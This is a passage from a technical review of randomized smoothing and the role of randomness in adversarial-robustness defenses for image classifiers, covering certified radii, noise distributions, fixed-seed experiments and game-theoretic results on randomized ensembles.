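1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the label with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

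The guarantee thus has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for any one image. The number of copies limits the radius, as shown here for σ = 0.5 when 99% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Copies with the leading label | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 1.14 |

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on pA stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Earlier defenses used far too few copies for certification. Dziedzic and Krishnan used about 16, and if 16 copies with noise of 0.03 all agree, the certified radius is about 0.01. With 100,000 copies, it would be at most 0.11, still well below the average Carlini–Wagner perturbation that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

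Predicting a label takes fewer copies than certifying a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per image. The classifier was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. The theorem guarantees that the majority label stays the same when an image moves by less than R. But an attacker who moves the image by almost R can bring the vote close to a tie, and the classifier will then often abstain.

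Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the vote and calibrating that network's predictions on a set of images. Such calibration normally gives guarantees only for images from the same source as the calibration set, and an attacker's images may not resemble those.

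In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the passes by treating the network as linear around the image and calculating how noise would spread its scores. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their sampling bound covers errors in sampling from the calculated distribution, but not the error of the linear approximation. That approximation assumes small noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Without a separate limit on the approximation error, the resulting radius is an estimate, not a guarantee like the one Cohen and colleagues prove.

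### Why the base classifier has to recognize noisy images

The theorem holds for any f, but the vote is useful only if f usually labels noisy copies correctly. Otherwise the vote returns a wrong label, or the procedure abstains because no label reaches one half.

An ordinary network usually fails in this way because, as Cohen and colleagues note, natural images and their noisy copies hardly overlap at moderately high σ, so ordinary training never shows the network images like the ones it has to classify. They therefore trained f on images with the same Gaussian noise. Lecuyer and colleagues found that removing the noise from training brought certified accuracy close to zero, and Lin and colleagues report a sharp drop on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unlike the weak perturbations in the early benchmarks, smoothing therefore does not work when simply added to an existing network.

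### What a certified radius covers

A radius of 0.5 covers any change with an L2 length below 0.5. Within that radius, an attacker can change a single colour value by about 127 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can move by only 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. On a 224 × 224 image, the limit is 0.33/255 per value. The usual budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so only a radius of at least 1.74 covers it completely.

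The defender can also compute a radius for an image that may have been attacked. If that radius is 0.5 and the clean original lies within 0.5 of the image, the attack has not changed the label. The label may still be wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that it stays the same within the radius.

The following are the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 in 2019, with a 110-layer ResNet as the base classifier.

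| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros mark radii beyond the limit of 3.8σ. Stronger noise reaches larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, and the defender has to choose σ in advance.

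On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The paper's summary table lists the 19% result under σ = 0.5, with 57% clean accuracy, but according to the detailed results it came from σ = 1.0, with 44% clean accuracy.

### Better base classifiers

Because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, researchers can raise certified accuracy by improving f alone. One approach is to train f on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. Another is to place a denoiser, such as a diffusion model, in front of a standard classifier and treat the two together as f.

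*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) collects published results for these approaches and adds its own. The table gives certified accuracy at three L2 radii. The figures for Cohen and colleagues use the best noise strength at each radius, so no single classifier achieved all of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
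|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43% | 22% | 7% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 63% | 37% | 18% | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| First denoising method | 55% | 37% | 15% | 41% | 30% | 19% |
| Second denoising method | 66% | 44% | 22% | 59% | 48% | 31% |
| Asymmetric noise chosen for each image | 81% | 77% | 68% | 62% | 58% | 50% |

Adversarial training and the better denoiser each add about 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. Both do so by making f label more of the noisy copies correctly, which raises pA, and the theorem stays the same.

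The theorem also allows f to be random, so it applies to the diffusion purifier DiffPure if the defender takes a majority vote. In this case, f is everything after the first noise step. That step adds noise of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10, so the certified radius would be about 0.4 if 99% of the purified copies received the same label. The white-box attacks that broke DiffPure at 8/255 do not contradict the theorem, because they could move an image much further than that radius.

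### Noise that differs from pixel to pixel

The values in the last row of the table are much higher than the others. Hong and colleagues give every colour value its own noise strength sᵢ and its own fixed offset. If ordinary noise certifies all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, the rescaled noise certifies all changes with ‖(δ₁/s₁, δ₂/s₂, ...)‖ ≤ R. The certified region is then an ellipsoid, longer along the colour values with stronger noise. The smallest sᵢ determines the ordinary certified radius.

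They tested three ways of choosing the noise. The first uses a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the image, and the second learns one pattern for the whole dataset. The third, which produced the figures in the table, uses two small networks to compute offsets and strengths for each image.

This third version has a serious problem because its proof keeps the offsets and strengths computed from the clean image while the attacker changes that image. A defender under attack receives only the altered image and would compute different values. Hong and colleagues discuss this concern about earlier methods, some of which store the noise settings and perform worse as a result. They answer that their certificate describes the region around the clean input and that the noise stays fixed during certification. This makes the theorem true, but it then describes a classifier that already has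 the clean image.

An extreme case shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the offset network recognizes the clean image as a frog and stamps a large "F" on it, and the base classifier reads only the stamp. Nearly all noisy copies would receive the correct label, so the certified radius would be large. But if a small change to the image made the offset network stamp a "T" instead, the system would give the wrong label. Learned offsets need not work this way, but the certificate does not rule this out, and Hong and colleagues observe that the network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise.

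The fixed and dataset-wide patterns avoid the problem because they do not depend on the image. They improved certified accuracy at a given radius only slightly, except that the fixed pattern lowered it on CIFAR-10. The results from the better denoising method are therefore a more realistic guide to what smoothing can certify, which is about two thirds of CIFAR-10 images and three fifths of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

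### Which noise certifies which norm

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the general form of the argument, which does not require Gaussian noise. A guarantee follows whenever the noise distributions around the original and attacked inputs are close enough. The shape of the noise determines which changes keep the two distributions close.

Uniform noise gives the simplest example. Noise between −B and B on every colour value spreads the copies of an image evenly over a cube with sides of length 2B. The attack shifts the cube, and the share of copies that leaves the original cube is at most the sum of |δᵢ|/(2B). The leading class can lose no more than that share of the vote, so it keeps its majority if

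‖δ‖₁ < 2B · (pA − ½).

Uniform noise certifies an L1 radius. Gaussian noise suits L2 because it is the same in every direction, so the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of the original input and of the input changed by δ depends only on the L2 length of δ. The changes that the theorem can certify therefore form exactly an L2 ball.

Hong and colleagues give formulas for the radius under several noise distributions. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.99 when every distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 per colour value. In the last row, the probability of the noise depends only on its largest value and falls exponentially as that value grows.

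| Noise | L1 radius | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.16 | 5.4/255 |
| Laplace | 1.38 | not given |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.1/255 |
| Exponential in the largest value | 0.85 | 0.3/255 |

Laplace noise gives the best guarantees in L1, about a fifth better than Gaussian noise. In L∞, Gaussian noise gives much better guarantees than even the distribution whose shape matches the norm. For a fixed amount of noise per colour value, that distribution's scale λ must be inversely proportional to the number of values. This dependence on image size does not appear in its formula, λ · log( 1/(2(1 − pA)) ), which therefore looks better than the Gaussian one.

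The L∞ radius certified with Gaussian noise is the L2 radius divided by √d, where d is the number of colour values. Other noise drawn independently for each value can hardly do better. Suppose the base classifier f uses only the average of all colour values and changes its label when that average passes a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by t raises the average by t, while independent noise with standard deviation σ moves it by only about σ/√d. With thousands of values, the average of the noise is almost normally distributed, whatever the distribution of each value. If pA is 0.99, a shift of about 2.33 · σ/√d is therefore enough to reverse the vote. Certifying a larger radius would require assumptions about f beyond pA.

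To certify an L∞ radius of 8/255 at pA = 0.99, the defender needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on a 224 × 224 image, which is five times the colour range. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because a classifier can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would reduce the noise from 5.2 to 0.75, but it would also shrink the image to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Higher resolution can therefore enlarge the L2 radius without enlarging the L∞ radius.

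This limit explains why smoothing compares poorly with adversarial training under the usual budget of 8/255. In the collected results, the original method certifies 9% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover that budget. Adversarially trained networks are 45% to 69% accurate under the attacks tried at the same budget. The true gap may be smaller, because the 9% is a proven minimum, while a better attack could lower the other figures.

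These results seem to conflict with the finding that Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise work about equally well against attackers unaware of the defense. The same averaging effect probably reconciles them. If a network's score depends on many colour values, the total effect of independent noise on the score is nearly normal for all three distributions, and only its standard deviation matters. A proof also has to cover base classifiers that depend on only a few values. Under uniform noise, such a classifier could detect with certainty that a pixel was changed, because its value can fall outside the range that the noise can reach from the original. Gaussian noise can reach any value, so it never reveals a change with certainty. The choice of distribution should therefore matter most for the guarantee and for attacks that change a few pixels strongly. The experiments that found the three distributions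 about equally effective did not include such attacks.

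## Experiments and theorems on whether randomness is needed

A defender can remove a defense's randomness but keep its noise by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every image. If the defense works just as well, its protection does not come from being unpredictable.

### Three defenses with a fixed seed

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reset the seed before each prediction in three published defenses. They then attacked the fixed-seed and random versions with PGD on CIFAR-10.

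For randomized smoothing, the random and fixed-noise versions had the same accuracy under attack when each prediction used about five or more noisy copies of the image. The original defense used 100. The match at 100 copies is weak evidence that randomness is unnecessary, because a vote over that many copies hardly varies and fixing the noise removes almost no randomness. The match at five copies is stronger evidence, since the vote still varies noticeably. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness to combining predictions from several points near the image.

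The second defense uses an energy-based model, a network that classifies an image and scores how probable the image is. The defense adds noise, then changes the image step by step to make it more probable. With one, two or five noisy copies, the fixed and random versions were almost equally robust at all four attack sizes tested. The single-copy result is the most informative, because no averaging could have hidden a difference.

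The seed did matter for the diffusion purifier DiffPure. Accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise for every prediction and 67% with one fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and using three matched the accuracy with fresh noise.

It is not entirely clear how much randomness the fixed seed removed. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random part, but the original defense also adds noise during the denoising steps. Resetting the seed would normally fix that noise too, unless the program generates it separately.

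### Two explanations for the gap

Lucas and colleagues conclude that the repair step provides most of DiffPure's robustness, since the fixed version kept 76% of the random version's accuracy. They attribute the robustness of the three defenses to averaging or repair rather than randomness.

That still leaves 21 points to explain. Some of the gap may be real protection, because an attack on a fixed seed can exploit one particular noise pattern, and fresh noise may undo a change that depends on that pattern. But the attack may also have been weaker against the random version, as early attacks on random defenses often were.

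The 88% figure favours the second explanation. DiffPure labels about 89% of clean images correctly, so the attack on the random version had almost no effect. Later attacks with better gradients cut accuracy to about half that. A second known noise pattern is also unlikely to add 16 points of real protection, because an attacker can compute the exact average of the gradients for two patterns. The ADBM study, which made the denoising steps deterministic instead of fixing the seed, also found a much smaller gap with exact gradients.

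A direct test would attack both the random and fixed-seed versions with exact gradients, averaging over many draws for the random one, until more steps and draws no longer lowered accuracy. If the accuracy gap between the versions closed, the original attack was too weak. If the gap remained, the evaluator could test the images made against the fixed seed on a version with fresh noise. Images that stopped working would depend on the known noise pattern. A third version, with a fixed seed hidden from the attacker, would separate the effect of hiding the seed from the effect of changing the noise each time. Lucas and colleagues do not determine how much knowing the seed helps an attacker.

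A deterministic defense also lets the evaluator check an attack by brute force. Lucas and colleagues restricted the search to between one and six directions and tested each point on a grid within an L2 distance of 0.5. They also ran PGD in the same directions. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any of the methods found. On a network with discontinuous activations, a defense already known to mask gradients, a single run of PGD found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%. The grid covers only a small fraction of the possible changes, so it can show that an attack is failing but not that a defense is robust.

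### An attacker who resubmits the same image

When a defense is random, an attacker gets a new chance with every submission. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each independent try, it does so on all N tries with probability p^N.

| Chance of a correct label per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
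| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

This attacker needs no gradients or scores and only has to notice when the label is wrong. The threat is realistic when the attacker can easily make many queries and needs only one error, as when someone tries to get a banned picture past a filter.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. At every vote size, including 100 copies, the random version became less accurate than the fixed one as the number of tries grew.

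Voting protects an image when a clear majority of its noisy copies receive the correct label, but not when the vote is close to a tie. Suppose that all errors go to a single wrong label. If 70% of noisy copies receive the correct label, a vote over 101 copies almost never fails, even in 100 submissions of the image. If only 60% do, each vote is correct about 98% of the time, and all 100 votes are correct only about 13% of the time.

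The advantage of a fixed seed holds on average over seeds, not for every image. If each of 1,000 images has a 0.99 chance of a correct label, a fixed seed labels about 990 of them correctly, however often the attacker resubmits them. If the attacker submits each image 100 times, fresh noise labels only about 366 of them correctly every time. But the fixed seed mislabels the other ten or so on every submission, while fresh noise would label each of them correctly on most submissions.

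Also, fixing the seed stops only an attacker who resubmits exactly the same image. An attacker who changes the image slightly between tries is running a query attack. Consistent answers make that attack easier, so the defender has to choose which of the two attackers to hinder.

### Fixed noise and the smoothing guarantee

The guarantee of randomized smoothing also no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed noise, because the certificate estimates the vote from noise drawn independently of the image. The attacker can choose the image to suit the known noise, so the few copies in the vote may no longer represent the full noise distribution. In Lucas and colleagues' tests, knowing the noise gave the attacker almost no advantage once the defense used five copies, but a stronger attack might exploit that knowledge.

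A randomized classifier can be made deterministic by drawing its random seeds in advance and taking a majority vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that this fixed classifier is, with high probability, nearly as robust as the random one if the number of seeds grows with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker.

A rough calculation gives the number of copies for one CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17^3072 possible attacked images. Suppose the random classifier labels each of them correctly on at least 70% of noise draws. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the probability that a vote over t fixed copies is wrong on any one of these images is at most e^(−0.08t). The probability that it is wrong on at least one is then below 1 if

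t > 3,072 · ln 17 / 0.08 ≈ 109,000.

Slightly more copies make that probability very small. The number of copies is close to the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used to certify an image, but it is more than 20,000 times the five copies at which the fixed and random versions matched.

### Why a random choice can beat each of its members

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker then chooses the best attack on it. If the defender picks between two classifiers at random for each image, the attacker knows the probability of each classifier being picked but not which one was picked.

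A small example shows how this can help. Each image is a single number, and the attacker can move it by at most 1. Frogs lie at 0 and make up 40% of the images. Trucks lie at −2 and 2, with 30% of the images at each point. Classifier A labels images above 0.9 as trucks and the rest as frogs, while classifier B labels images below −0.9 as trucks and the rest as frogs. Moving a frog to 1 fools A, and moving it to −1 fools B, but no allowed move fools both.

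| Classifier | Frogs correct under attack | Trucks correct under attack | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| A or B, picked at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Frog" only if both answer "frog" | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| "Frog" if either answers "frog" | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The random choice beats both A and B, but the best deterministic combination of the two beats the random choice. Pinot and colleagues prove the stronger claim that a defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by randomly mixing it with another. Their proof assumes that there are two classes, that the attacker does not randomize, and that the attacker incurs a penalty either for each image changed or for the length of the change.

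The argument depends on the penalty. Let h₁ be any classifier, and let h₂ be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per changed image, and the defender uses h₁ 95% of the time and h₂ the rest. An attack that fools only h₁ scores 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, compared with 0.9 if the defender always used h₁. An attack that fools only h₂ scores 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the attacker won't use it. Most robustness tests attack every image without a penalty, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

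*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the game to attackers who also randomize. It proves that the defender can then do essentially as well by moving first as by moving second. This shows that good random strategies exist, but not that they beat the best deterministic classifier.

### A trained mixture under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks for CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained the first, trained the second on adversarial examples made against the first, and picked between them at random. Under PGD at a budget of 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for the first network alone. The attack used the exact average loss over the two networks, so it had no sampling noise.

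Even so, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack was unsuitable. Suppose two classifiers have flat boundaries at right angles, each 0.8 from the image, and the attacker's L2 budget is 1. Moving straight toward either boundary fools one classifier, so it succeeds half the time. Moving along the average of the two directions brings the image only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither classifier.

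Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack takes the classifiers one at a time, searching for a change that fools each one and keeping it only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. Against a pair of ResNet-20 networks trained with Pinot's method, accuracy was 61.1% under the averaged attack and 40.7% under the new one. The first network alone was 45.7% accurate under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of picking each network, the mixture was most robust when it used only the first.

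The averaged attack did even worse against a random choice among three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Accuracy at 8/255 was 43.4% under the averaged attack but only 14.9% under the new one, even though each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others. The tests of DRIFT also averaged gradients over deliberately dissimilar filters, so they may have overstated its robustness too.

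### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, drop the penalty and measure average accuracy against an attacker who knows everything except the random draw. They prove that, when there are two classes, for every random classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust.

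Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "frog". For any threshold α between 0 and 1, a deterministic classifier can answer "frog" whenever h(x) > α. Let R be the error rate under the best attack. For a random choice among finitely many classifiers, or for input noise with a probability density,

R(random classifier) = average of R(threshold α) over all α from 0 to 1.

Some threshold must do at least as well as the average. In the frog and truck example, thresholds below one half give 40% accuracy and the others give 60%, which average to the random classifier's 50%.

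The defender still has to find the right threshold. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), proves that a random choice among classifiers is at least as robust as the worst of them. It also gives an example in which averaging two classifiers' scores produces a deterministic classifier less robust than either. Replacing a random choice with an average can therefore reduce robustness.

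For input noise, h(x) is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels "frog". The threshold rule is then randomized smoothing with a cutoff that may differ from one half. With two classes, smoothing at the best cutoff is at least as robust as a prediction from one noisy copy. The theorem assumes the defender knows the exact share, but a real defender has to estimate it from finitely many copies, using either fresh noise or a fixed seed.

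Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also work out when mixing beats the best original classifier. For each image, they take the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time and subtract the largest share that a single change fools together. Mixing helps if this difference, averaged over images, exceeds the gap between the classifiers' average error rate and the lowest error rate among them. In the example, A and B have equal error rates, so any positive average difference is enough.

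The condition also applies to input noise. Pinot and colleagues point out that a classifier with added noise is an infinite mixture, with one classifier for each draw. Each draw shifts the base classifier's boundary. If the boundary is flat, the shifted boundaries are all parallel, so a perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary within budget also crosses the nearer ones. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing then does no better than the best single classifier in the mixture. If the boundary is curved or has narrow protrusions, the classifiers from different draws can be vulnerable in different directions, and mixing may help.

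### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one. For example, suppose three images of different classes are each 1.9 apart, and the attacker can move each by up to 1 in L2 distance. Any two images can reach a common point, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier has to choose one class at each common point, so it can protect only one of the three images, for an accuracy of 33%. A random classifier can choose each of the two classes half the time, so it classifies every image correctly with 50% probability. The example doesn't work with only two classes, because at least two of the images would share a label and the classifier wouldn't have to choose between them.

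Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such conflicts in data sets made of separate points. They identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct several data sets on which randomness significantly lowers the best possible error rate.

These gains may be rare for photographs. At a budget of 8/255, perturbations can make two images identical only if no colour value differs by more than 16/255. Photographs of different classes should seldom be that similar. Randomness could matter more because training produces only some of the possible classifiers. In the 2023 paper's example of four points in a plane, a random choice between two straight boundaries beats any single one.

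Neither result implies that adding noise to the input will help. In the triangle, the best random classifier gives each label probability one half where an input could have come from either of two images, and is deterministic elsewhere. Gaussian noise produces probabilities that depend on the base classifier and the noise strength, and these need not be close to the best ones.

The random classifier's advantage also depends on measuring average accuracy. If the attacker can submit each image in the triangle twice and needs only one error, the random classifier's accuracy falls from 50% to 25%, below the best deterministic classifier's 33%.
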